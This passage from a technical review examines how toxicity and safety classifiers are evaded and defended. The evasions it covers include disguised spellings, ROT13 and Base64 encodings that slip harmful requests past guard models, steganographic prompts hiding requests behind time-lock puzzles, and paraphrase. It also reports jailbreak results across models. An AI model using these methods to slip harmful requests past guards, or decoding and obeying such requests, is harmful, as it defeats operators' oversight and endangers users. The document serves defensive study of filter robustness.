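They also built a denoising model, which learns to recover the original words from disguised ones. It uses both the letters of each word and the surrounding words, so it can in principle treat "duck" in a sentence about a pond differently from "duck" in an insult. A separate classifier then uses the model's internal values to classify the comment. Developers need to know roughly what kinds of character changes to expect, but not which words people will disguise.

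The table shows recall for BERT, for the denoising model, and for a combination that averages their scores.

| Data and model | Plain text | Disguised text | Disguised text, after training on similar disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, BERT | 91% | 60% | 77% |
| Wikipedia comments, denoising model | 89% | 60% | 73% |
| Wikipedia comments, both | Not reported | 73% | 80% |
| Tweets, BERT | 72% | 34% | 45% |
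| Tweets, denoising model | 74% | 39% | 60% |
| Tweets, both | Not reported | 40% | 60% |

Training on disguised text recovered about half of the performance BERT had lost on Wikipedia comments and about a quarter of what it had lost on tweets. Disguising the Wikipedia comments had lowered BERT's recall from 91% to 60% but its AUC only from 97 to 90, so the problem would have seemed much smaller judged by AUC alone.

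The denoising model coped better with altered letters, and BERT coped better with the repeated harmless phrases. The jump to 73% from combining them without extra training overstates the improvement. The F1 scores imply that the share of flagged comments that were really toxic fell from about 59% for BERT to 50% for the combination, so the combination caught more toxic comments partly because it flagged more comments overall. After training on disguised text, the combination did improve on BERT, catching more toxic comments with about the same share of false flags.

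The training also made BERT slightly worse on undisguised text. Its F1 score on Wikipedia comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653. It still caught about 90% of toxic comments, but the share of flagged comments that were toxic fell from about 55% to 51%. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the models adapted too closely to the artificial disguises.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) identifies the attention heads, small components of a transformer, that contribute most to a classifier's mistakes on disguised text, and switches them off. This requires no new training. Compared with adding training examples, it worked better on Jigsaw's comments but worse on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

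Switching off heads in a RoBERTa classifier lowered its accuracy on plain text by only 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the test comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were toxic. If the comments were otherwise similar, these figures imply that the classifier caught about 41 percentage points fewer of the plain toxic comments, a serious loss for a toxicity classifier. The drop in accuracy looks small on an ordinary forum only because most comments there are harmless.

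### Whether the training carries over to new disguises

People who want to evade a filter can switch to a disguise that its developers didn't include in training. The most encouraging evidence that training can help against unfamiliar disguises comes from Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. They wrote a search program, ToxicTrap, that tries small changes to a toxic text until a classifier no longer flags it. Against a BERT classifier for offensive tweets, it succeeded 72% of the time. Training on examples from ToxicTrap lowered this to 11%. Training on examples from five other search programs, with none from ToxicTrap, lowered it to 6%.

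It was also an adaptive test, because the program searched again for changes that worked on the retrained classifier. But there are three reasons not to read too much into the 6%:

- All the programs draw on similar changes, mainly to letters and single words. Bespalov and colleagues themselves suggest that the unseen attack may share patterns with the ones in training. The result therefore concerns a new combination of familiar changes more than a new kind of disguise.
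- The success rate counts only toxic texts that the classifier recognised in plain form. After training on the five programs, average recall across the three categories of tweet fell from 71% to 64%. Some of the texts that would have been easy to disguise may have dropped out of the count because the classifier now missed them anyway.
- The programs altered only toxic tweets, so a habit of flagging odd spelling would also have lowered the success rate.

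However, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training but less well against others. Kurita and colleagues describe a similar result from machine translation, where training on artificial spelling errors helped with similar artificial errors but not with the ones people really make.

These findings are compatible if a model's performance on a new disguise depends on how similar that disguise is to the ones it was trained on. A model trained on doubled and swapped letters will probably handle a word that has both. There is much less reason to expect it to handle reordered Korean syllables. Training on several kinds of disguise is therefore safer than training on one, but testing on another mixture of the same changes can't show how the model would handle a new kind of disguise.

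Developers can also keep updating the classifier as new disguises appear, which researchers call continual learning. But training a neural network only on this month's spellings can overwrite what it learned from last month's. A common solution is to mix some older examples into each round of training. Kang and colleagues designed their 2024 collection of nine disguises for research on changing perturbations, so it suits tests of continual learning better than a benchmark with a single disguise. Even a classifier that retains all its earlier training will lag behind new disguises at first, because somebody has to notice each one and label examples of it.

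### Proving that small edits can't change the verdict

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that a classifier's label for a text stays the same under every change within a stated limit, so the defense doesn't depend on guessing which disguise comes next. The limit is often an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

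The most practical method for large models is randomised smoothing. It makes thousands of copies of the text and randomly deletes most of the words from each one. An ordinary classifier then labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the result. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the deletion-based version, first used to detect malicious software. Huang and colleagues extended it to text with any number of categories.

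Their guarantee works as follows. Let *p* be the probability of deleting each word. Let *a* be a lower bound on the winning verdict's share of the votes, and *b* an upper bound on the runner-up's share, with *a* at least as large as *b*. The verdict is then the same for every text within *r* word edits, where

r = ⌊log_p((2 + b − a) / 2)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Because *a* and *b* come from a random sample of copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments.

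Suppose the software deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and the votes are 95% "toxic" and 5% "harmless". The expression inside the logarithm is 0.55, and *r* is 5, so no edit to five words or fewer can change the verdict.

We can see why from substitutions. A changed word can affect a copy only if it survives the deletion. With five changed words, all five are deleted in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the copies, and the original text could have produced those same copies. In the worst case, the other 41% all switch from the winning label to the other, which cuts the winner's lead from 90 points to 8. With six changed words, the lead could shrink by 94 points, so the guarantee fails.

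The same formula limits how strong a guarantee can be. Even if every copy gets the same verdict, *r* can't exceed 6 at a deletion rate of 90%. A higher rate allows a larger *r* but leaves the classifier less text. Huang and colleagues reached a median *r* of 2 to 8 words on five datasets with average text lengths of 38 to 385 words. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

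Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each text to reach a verdict and 4,000 to calculate the guarantee, so a forum that scored every comment this way would do 5,000 times as much classification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that imitates a computationally demanding certificate with less computation, and limits how often it wrongly approves an input. However, the guarantee then holds only on average, not for each input.

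### Why the proofs suit spam better than insults

None of the five datasets in *CERT-ED* is about toxicity. They cover news topics, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, where the evidence for a label is usually spread through the whole text. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word such as "not" can matter so much.

Short insults are much harder to handle. At a deletion rate of 90%, all three words of "You're just silly" disappear from 73% of the copies. The classifier gives every blank copy the same label, so the blank copies decide the vote, and every three-word comment would get the same result whether or not it was an insult. Even at a rate of 80%, the lowest in the experiments, 51% of the copies would be blank.

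*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50%. But its basic method never goes below the fixed deletion rate it replaces, because short texts would otherwise get no guarantee, so it doesn't solve the problem of three-word comments.

*CERT-ED* also reports up to 30 orders of magnitude more certified variants of a typical text. Judging by its figures, each additional word edit multiplies the number of possible variants by several million, so this gain amounts to only four or five more word edits.

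More fundamentally, no method can give a word-level guarantee for an insult that depends on one word. "You're just silly" and "You're just early" differ by one word. If changing one word can't change the verdict on the first, both comments must get the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. An accurate classifier must therefore have an *r* of zero for "You're just silly".

Counting edits by character is more precise, because it puts "silly" closer to "s1lly" than to "early". Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how far one character edit can move the classifier's scores. If the winning category leads by 2.3 and one edit can shrink the lead by at most 1, two edits can't change the verdict. The calculation needs no random copies, so the guarantee is certain. For most texts, the calculation took about a hundredth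 of a second or less.

The classifiers that the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues works on are weak. On a set of news articles, the best one classified 75% of the plain texts correctly. It was both correct and certified against one character edit for 39% of the texts, and against two edits for 14%. The RoBERTa model that *CERT-ED* used as a baseline classified 95% of plain texts correctly on the same dataset, but the method doesn't cover transformers, partly because changing a single letter can alter several tokens in an ordinary tokenizer.

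Other certificates specify which words may change. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a number of substituted words, so its guarantee doesn't cover a text with one word added, or one where spacing out the letters of "silly" turns one word into five. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) is closer to moderators' needs because it deals with toxic comments. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of each common toxic word, meaning the words whose lists of numbers are most similar, and tests whether a small transformer keeps the same classification throughout the region around them. This can cover a swap for a similar insult without requiring the same classification for "early".

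It still changes one word at a time within a fixed sentence, whereas a free paraphrase can change the length, the order and every word. "You and good sense have yet to meet" shares no word with "You're just silly", and turning the second into the first takes three substitutions and five insertions. A guarantee covering those eight edits would also cover every other comment of up to eight words, including "Thank you for the lovely photographs". Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. To certify a paraphrase, somebody would have to define exactly which sentences mean the same thing, then prove that the classifier treats them all alike.

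## Ciphers and encodings that the classifier cannot read

The ROT13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning "silly" into "fvyyl". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher again gives "silly" back.

Obfuscating "silly" as "s1lly" leaves most of the word intact, but ROT13 turns it into "fvyyl", which has no letter in its original place. The result contains no fragment familiar to a classifier, whether it processes word pieces or bytes, and a spelling corrector would have to change all five letters.

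ROT13 preserves patterns such as word length, and it always turns "l" into "y". A classifier that saw enough ROT13 in training could learn "fvyyl" ("silly") as it would a word in a foreign language. Base64 is harder to learn this way because it converts three bytes at a time into four characters, so the same word can look quite different depending on where it falls in the text. For example, "silly" becomes "c2lsbHk=", but with a space in front it becomes "IHNpbGx5".

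### The capability gap

Encoding works as an evasion only if the classifier can't decode the text and the model behind it can. The full argument has five premises:

1. The encoded request means the same as the original to any reader who can decode it.
2. The classifier can't decode it, so the score doesn't depend on what the request means.
3. The score is below the threshold.
4. The language model behind the classifier can decode the request.
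5. The model answers the request instead of refusing it.

If all five are true, the model answers a harmful request that the classifier might have blocked if it had been written in plain text. The capability gap is the difference between what the classifier can decode and what the model can decode.

The first premise is true of every reversible rule, but the others depend on the system. Some classifiers flag any text that looks odd, and some models can't read the encoding. For example, the four small chat models that Zhang and colleagues tested couldn't read Base64.

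The gap exists partly because operators choose small classifiers to save time and money, and partly because of how the classifiers are trained. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most available guard models learned from datasets derived from the same collection of conversations, HH-RLHF, and are unlikely to have seen ciphers during fine-tuning.

How a guard model answers probably matters too, because it usually gives its verdict at once, whereas a chat model can write out the decoded text before responding. A guard model may therefore fail on a cipher that the general-purpose model it was built from could decode step by step.

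The gap can also grow when an operator replaces the main model with a more capable one but keeps the same classifier, because the new model may be able to read encodings that the old model couldn't.

### Passing everything or flagging everything

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 Base64 prompts that its classifier can't decode, and 50 of them are harmful. If the classifier passes them all, it misses the 50 harmful prompts, and if it flags them all, it blocks 950 harmless ones.

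A threshold in between doesn't help. If the classifier flags 30% of the prompts for reasons unrelated to their meaning, it will catch about 15 harmful prompts and block about 285 harmless ones. About 5% of the flagged prompts are harmful, the same share as among all 1,000, so the classifier's output gives no information about which ones are harmful. The operator can only choose whether to accept Base64 at all.

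A classifier may still find a few clues without decoding anything, such as the prompt's length or any plain text around the encoded part, but these don't reveal the encoded content.

In tests with ciphers, classifiers have both missed unsafe prompts and flagged harmless ones. The 15 models in the Joint Research Centre's study let through an average of 75% of unsafe prompts written in ROT13. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports that a GPT-4 guardrail flagged 96.1% of completely harmless multi-turn prompts in its cipher tests.

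Refusing all encoded text is the right choice for some services. Hardly anyone would be affected if a toy shop's chatbot refused Base64, but a programming assistant that did so would get in the way of programmers, who use encodings every day. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a set of guard models, pairs risky examples of encoding with harmless ones, such as a Base64 message that decodes to "Hello World" and a question about why web addresses replace a space with "%20".

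People can also encode text by accident. A Russian speaker who forgets to switch keyboard layouts types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"). A chatbot that refused everything it couldn't read would refuse this greeting.

### Decoding before classifying

A better option is to decode the text and classify the result. *Reflex-Guard*, from August 2026, describes a small guard that searches each prompt for Base64, decodes any it finds, and adds the label "DECODED". An embedding model then converts the text into 384 numbers, and a separate classifier turns them into a score. The preparation adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to a check that takes about 45 milliseconds.

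The guard flagged all 100 harmful Base64 prompts with decoding and 7 without it, at its default threshold of 0.25. The average score was 0.63 with decoding and 0.09 without. Because the test used only 100 prompts, the true detection rate with decoding could be as low as about 96%.

More importantly, the test included no harmless encoded prompts. All 2,000 harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary questions and writing tasks. We therefore can't calculate a harm gap for Base64, and a guard that flagged every decoded prompt would also have scored 100%.

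The low scores without decoding are some evidence against this explanation, because they show that the classifier doesn't flag Base64 merely for looking strange. But the "DECODED" label or decoding errors could still have raised the scores. The developers could easily run the missing control by encoding 100 of their harmless prompts and counting how many the guard flags.

Two other details make it harder to judge the guard's false alarms:

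- *Reflex-Guard* gives a formula that treats any four characters from the Base64 alphabet as a sign of Base64. Taken literally, this would include the word "just". The software presumably makes further checks that the formula leaves out, such as whether the decoded text is readable.
- The figures for plain harmless prompts don't seem to agree. At the default threshold, 95.2% of the prompts that the classifier flagged were harmful, so it must have flagged some harmless ones. Yet *Reflex-Guard* also reports that none of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027.

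Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) covered more encodings in *DecipherGuard*, which puts a Base64 decoder, automatic translation and a program that reverses alphabet shifts in front of Llama Guard. They tested it on ten kinds of disguise, several of which weren't encodings. Llama Guard alone blocked 57.7% of the disguised prompts, and adding the decoders raised this to 76.2%.

Further training on disguised prompts raised the share much more, to 91.7% without any decoders. Adding the decoders to the trained guard brought it only to 92.1%, perhaps because the guard had already learned to flag the same disguises. If it learned to flag them by their appearance, it would also flag harmless text in the same encodings. Decoders avoid that problem because they give the classifier ordinary text to judge.

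Decoders have to run before the software divides a long text into windows. Base64 works in groups of four characters, so if a window starts in the middle of a group, decoding from that point produces nonsense. A longer overlap between windows doesn't reliably fix this, because the next window can start in the middle of a group too. ROT13 doesn't have this problem, since it encodes each letter separately.

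A decoder's main limitation is that it must have the rule or find it. Software can try all 25 ways to shift the alphabet, but not all of the about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to replace each letter with another. It can often solve the second kind of cipher from letter frequencies if the text is long enough, but a very short text may fit several solutions.

### Training the classifier on a cipher

Developers can also train the classifier to read a particular encoding. Oblakov and colleagues did this with Russian text in the wrong keyboard layout. At first, their training data turned the letters б, ж, х, ъ and ю into punctuation marks, as a real keyboard does, but their test left those letters unchanged.

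An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful prompts in this test. After Oblakov and colleagues made the two rules match and changed the mix of disguised text in training, the guard missed 12.5%, with no increase in model size.

They made several changes at once, so the mismatch may explain only part of the improvement. But if the mismatch explains much of the improvement, the early version had learned a specific set of letter substitutions, not how to decode in general. A person who could read the first version of the cipher would have little trouble with five letters left in Russian. The 12.5% is also weak evidence about unfamiliar ciphers, because by then the test used the same rule as the training data.

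### Rules that the filter doesn't know

A user and a language model can agree on a new encoding during a conversation, so developers can't prepare for every possible rule. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that this puts a limit on any filter that judges meaning. Their main theorem is about filters that check a model's answers, and it makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rule to its answer if the user asks it to.
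- The user may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rules the user knows.
- If an answer is forbidden, every encoded version of it is also forbidden for a user who can decode it.

They prove that a filter that satisfies these conditions must either allow every answer or forbid every answer. Suppose a filter allows "The weather is lovely" and forbids "You're just silly". A reversible rule can swap these two sentences and leave everything else unchanged. If the user and the model have agreed on this rule, "The weather is lovely" means "You're just silly", so the filter must forbid it. The same argument applies to every other sentence the filter allows.

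The proof is correct, but it treats a sentence that could be a disguised insult as if it were one. That makes sense if the aim is to guarantee that nothing harmful gets through, but it is much too strict for an ordinary filter, which people judge by its error rates. Almost everyone who writes "The weather is lovely" is talking about the weather, so a filter that allows it will nearly always be right.

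The swap is also impractical, because somebody would have to choose both sentences in advance. Glukhov and colleagues accept that an attacker would usually need a general rule, such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like random characters, and an operator can refuse to pass it on.

The first assumption was doubtful in 2023, because language models often made mistakes in long mechanical tasks. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to a code interpreter could avoid those mistakes. Models have become much more capable since then, so the assumption is now more realistic.

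The theorem doesn't cover filters that check prompts, or filters that see both the prompt and the answer. For prompts, Glukhov and colleagues offer a looser argument based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Since a prompt can contain a program, they argue, no filter can judge the meaning of every prompt correctly.

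Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept prompts of limited length. The theorem also doesn't establish how many programs a filter can judge correctly. Virus scanners are useful despite having the same theoretical limit.

An operator who needs a guarantee could allow only prompts and answers from an approved list. This might suit a bank's help page with fifty standard questions. But Glukhov and colleagues note that the system would then work like a large lookup table, which removes most of the reason for using a language model.

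### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most classifiers do far less computation than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no classifier limited in this way can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The best-known kind starts with a number *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver takes another number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

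solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut by subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. Dividing the exponent 2⁵ = 32 by 20 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4.

The shortcut saves no work with such small numbers. But if *t* is a billion, the solver has to do a billion squarings one after the other, so using more computers doesn't help. The creator still needs only a short calculation because they know the primes, which nobody else can find in a reasonable time if *n* is large enough.

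Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt. The sender encrypts the request into a random-looking string, using the puzzle's solution as the key. A text generator then writes an ordinary prompt, using the string to make the word choices it would normally make at random.

If the next word in "Write a poem about a … boat" is equally likely to be "red", "green", "blue" or "grey", choosing "blue" can represent two binary digits of the string. A prompt with enough such choices can encode the whole string and still read like any other prompt.

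The model behind the filter recovers the string from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter too slow to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary request for a poem. Refusing unreadable text doesn't stop this attack, because the prompt is readable.

The theorem depends on these conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.
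- Innocent prompts vary enough to carry a hidden string.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no full access to its internal workings.
- The model is one that looks for hidden strings and obeys them.

The last condition most limits the result's practical importance. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist, but accept that it may behave in a contrived way. Given the prompt above, an ordinary chat model would write a poem about a blue boat.

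They reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn into real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed theoretical. This is a fair warning for operators who run a model from a developer they don't trust, but it is less relevant to those who mainly worry about users typing in ROT13.

Classifiers miss ROT13 because nobody trained them on it or gave them a decoder, and developers can fix both. A few lines of code can decode ROT13 in far less time than a classifier takes to score text, so the theorem doesn't explain why classifiers miss it.

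Rewording every prompt before it reaches the model is another possible defence, since it could scramble the choices that carry the string, but Ball and colleagues show that this can fail too. Some systems mark machine-written text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, a hidden request can too.

### Stronger classifiers and checks on the answer

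The theorem about fast filters does not apply to a filter that can do as much computation as the model. Such a filter would probably also read most of the encodings that the model can read. But it would roughly double the computation for each request, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would make sure that such a powerful filter was itself safe. An operator who trusted the filter could use it in place of the original model.

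Sending only odd-looking prompts to the stronger classifier takes less computation than sending every prompt. If 1% of prompts look encoded and the stronger classifier takes ten seconds, the average delay rises by a tenth of a second. Someone who sends "ghbdtn" by mistake waits the extra ten seconds but still gets an answer. The software must be able to detect that a prompt looks odd, which is easy for Base64 but impossible for the poem about the boat.

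The operator can also check the model's answer, which is often in plain language even when the question isn't. If the model encodes its answer too, this check fails unless the operator decodes or refuses encoded answers. Ball and colleagues separately prove that no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can recognise harmful answers in a case where the harm depends on a puzzle hidden in the answer. They note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as it is in a plain insult.

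### Whether encoding still works on the models themselves

Even when a classifier can't read a cipher, the model behind it may decode a harmful request and refuse it, because the model has its own safety training.

Two studies that tested models directly reached very different results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that fixed disguises, including encodings, were almost useless against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found that obfuscation, a category that includes encodings, was among the most effective methods on seven open-weight models.

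The choice of models probably explains most of the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 are recent frontier models, while the seven open-weight models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and include older ones such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The two studies also defined success differently, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much.

Encoding is probably most dangerous for models that can decode a text but have weak safety training. Less capable models can't decode the request, and the best-trained models usually decode it and refuse. Operators of mid-sized open-weight models therefore have the most to gain from putting a decoder in front of the classifier, and good test results on frontier models are weak evidence that their own models are safe.

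## Paraphrase, euphemism and implied meaning

Decoding can turn "fvyyl" back into "silly", and cleaning can correct odd characters and spellings, but neither helps with a polite insult such as "You and good sense have yet to meet", which is already plain English. To catch it, a classifier has to recognise what it means. The 15 guard models in the Joint Research Centre's study missed 30% of veiled requests on average.

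### Four kinds of rewording

Someone who rewords "You're just silly" may keep the insult or lose it:

| Kind | Example | What happens to the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You haven't a grain of sense." | It stays, in other words |
| Code word | "You're such a marigold," on a forum whose members call fools marigolds | It stays, for readers who know the code |
| Implied insult | "I'll say it again, more slowly this time." | It stays, for readers who draw the inference |
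| Harmless rewording | "I don't think that's right." | It disappears |

A harmless rewording isn't an evasion, because a low toxicity score is correct for it. The other kinds of rewording can be evasions, and they sometimes overlap. For example, "You and good sense have yet to meet" paraphrases the original comment and also leaves the reader to infer the insult.

Code words, of which euphemisms are a milder kind, mean different things to different audiences. If a forum uses "marigold" as a code word, a moderator who doesn't know the forum's slang will think the post is about a flower. Once moderators learn the code, they can add "marigold" to a word list, but the list will then also flag posts about gardening that mention the flower.

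Paraphrases are the easiest kind to study because they can be compared with the original text, while an implied insult often has no plain original. Most of the test sets described below contain texts that were implicit when first written, so they measure how often a classifier misses implied hostility, not how often rewording gets a flagged text past it.

### Why people disagree about the labels

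"What a brave haircut" could be a compliment, a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger. An annotator usually sees only the sentence and has to guess which is meant.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in *ToxiGen*. They asked three people to rate how harmful each of 792 machine-written statements about minority groups was, then sorted the ratings into "non-toxic", "ambiguous" and "toxic". All three agreed on 55% of the statements, two agreed on 38%, and each chose a different category for the remaining 7%. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

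Where the vote was two to one, replacing a single annotator could have changed the label. This limits what any error rate on such data can show. Let *t* be a classifier's real error rate and *e* the share of labels that a better-informed panel would reverse. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are only two labels, then

measured error = t(1 − e) + e(1 − t)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will have a measured error rate of 10%. Real error rates of 5% and 10% will be measured as 14% and 18%, so the difference between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4. The formula assumes that every text has a right answer, which is doubtful for the haircut example.

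Annotators can agree much more when researchers leave out the difficult cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, reported agreement of 0.93 on the same scale. They did not test humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on people's values. They also removed 173 of their 3,901 test sentences after annotation, because people had disagreed about those sentences or about others made from the same templates. HateCheck's error rates are therefore more reliable than ToxiGen's, but they apply only to clear cases.

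Evasions are also hard to count because a lower score may mean that the text is no longer harmful. Hartvigsen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write statements from 62 toxic prompts, both normally and with a classifier's score steering it towards less toxic wording. People judged 68% of the normal statements to be toxic, but only 40% of the steered ones.

### Classifiers that rely on particular words

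A classifier that scores comments by their individual words can flag harmless text and miss polite hostility. Suppose "silly" appears in 100 training comments, 90 of which are insults. If the classifier used only that word, it would give "Nobody should call you silly" a score of 0.9. It would miss "I'll say it again, more slowly this time", which contains no word common in insults.

Training data encourage classifiers to rely on swear words and slurs, although classifiers also use the surrounding words. Hartvigsen and colleagues checked existing datasets against a list of swear words and slurs. In two widely used collections of tweets, only 30% and 26% of the texts contained none of the listed words, so these collections contain few examples of hostility in polite language.

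HateCheck tests for this shortcut. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 groups of short English sentences. Eighteen groups express hatred of a protected group, such as disabled people or immigrants. The other eleven are harmless but resemble the hateful ones as closely as possible. They include sentences that quote a hateful remark in order to criticise it, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility.

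The table shows the share of correct classifications for some of the groups. The two BERT models were each trained on one of the tweet collections with few polite examples. The Perspective results are from December 2020.

| Test | Correct verdict | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated hatred | Flag | 89% | 91% | 99% |
| Implied contempt | Flag | 71% | 61% | 85% |
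| Swearing without hatred | Pass | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Hateful statement, negated | Pass | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Hateful remark, quoted to criticise it | Pass | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Pass | 40% | 33% | 28% |

All three models did worse on implied contempt than on plainly stated hatred, and much worse still on hateful phrases that were negated or quoted. They had learned to treat a hateful phrase as a sign of hate speech, and a "no" in front of it or quotation marks around it made little difference, so classifiers like these penalise people who speak up against abuse.

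The results for swearing show that a model can learn more than one use of a word. The first tweet collection contains a lot of offensive but non-hateful language, which Röttger and colleagues labelled as non-hateful when they trained the model. The failures on negation and quotation may therefore come more from the training data than from the network's design.

A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, passed 96% of the negated statements, the highest share of the four, but it rarely flagged anything. It flagged 9% of all the hateful sentences and 13% of the harmless ones, a harm gap of −4 points, compared with 38 for Perspective. Perspective's gap would probably have been wider on an ordinary forum, where few harmless comments resemble hateful ones this closely.

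Changing the threshold would only trade missed contempt for wrongly flagged quotations.

### Later results on the same problem

Language models don't necessarily avoid this trade-off. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three of them on HateCheck, using several definitions of hate speech, and averaged the errors. Llama 3 missed less than 6% of the implied contempt, but it wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quoted hate to criticise it. Mistral wrongly flagged 77% of the quotations and missed 42% of the implied contempt, and the figures for Flan-T5 were 85% and 29%.

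Researchers now use HateCheck to audit newer models, as *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) does with four language models. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, found that Gemini and OpenAI's o3 did worse on implied contempt than on openly dehumanising statements. The gap that Röttger and colleagues found in 2020 therefore still exists several generations of models later, at least in some languages.

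Commercial services have the same weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five of them, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Perspective, with more than five million queries. All five missed too much implicit hate, which includes stereotypes, sarcasm, metaphor and code words. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

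### What training on implied hate achieves

ToxiGen was an attempt to improve the data used to train toxicity classifiers. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half generated from toxic prompts and half from harmless ones. Of these statements, 98.2% contain no swear word or slur. Because each group appears equally often in both halves, a model can't do well by flagging every mention of a group.

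Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two existing classifiers on these statements and measured the AUC before and after (50 is guessing):

| Test data | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen's own statements | 57 → 96 | 57 → 93 |
| Social media posts about stereotypes | 60 → 71 | 65 → 70 |
| Tweets with implicit hate | 60 → 67 | 57 → 66 |
| Sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier | 47 → 66 | 49 → 54 |

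Before training, HateBERT and RoBERTa were both close to guessing on ToxiGen. Afterwards they were nearly perfect, but improved much less on text written by people. Part of the gain on ToxiGen probably came from learning how GPT-3 writes about these subjects. The paper's summary reports an improvement of 7 to 19% on human-written data, which fits HateBERT but not RoBERTa, whose gains were 5, 9 and 5 points.

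The training labels were also unreliable. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each training statement according to its prompt, yet people had judged only about two thirds of the normal statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. Many harmless statements must therefore have carried a toxic label. The training still helped on human-written text, which is encouraging, but it may also have made the models flag too much harmless text. AUC wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

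### How far rewording moves a guard model's score

*Guarding the Meaning*, from Qualcomm, tests paraphrase more directly. The researchers took chatbot answers to ToxiGen's prompts, had a small language model reword each answer several times, and gave all the versions to six guard models. The scores here are reversed, so 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe. An answer counted as flipped if any reworded version scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

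After rewording, fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently classified as safe flipped to unsafe. Between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe flipped to safe, depending on the model. The second kind of change is more worrying because the reworded answer would have passed the guard.

These high percentages call for some caution. An answer counts as flipped if any one of its rewordings flips, so if each of ten rewordings had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the rate would be about 40%. Several of the figures are also round (50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00%), which suggests that this group contained few answers.

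Some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning too. The same small language model wrote and checked them, and on a standard test only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted had nearly the same meaning. It was probably more accurate on deliberate rewordings, because most pairs in the test weren't paraphrases. But one accepted pair was "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3 8B gave the first a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90. In a conversation about immigrants, the first is hostile, while the second sounds like advice about a building, so the higher score may well have been right.

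The proposed remedy is to train the guard to give all versions of an answer the same score. It needs no human labels:

1. The software collects the guard's scores for one set of rewordings.
2. It chooses a single target score for the whole set.
3. Training adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target.

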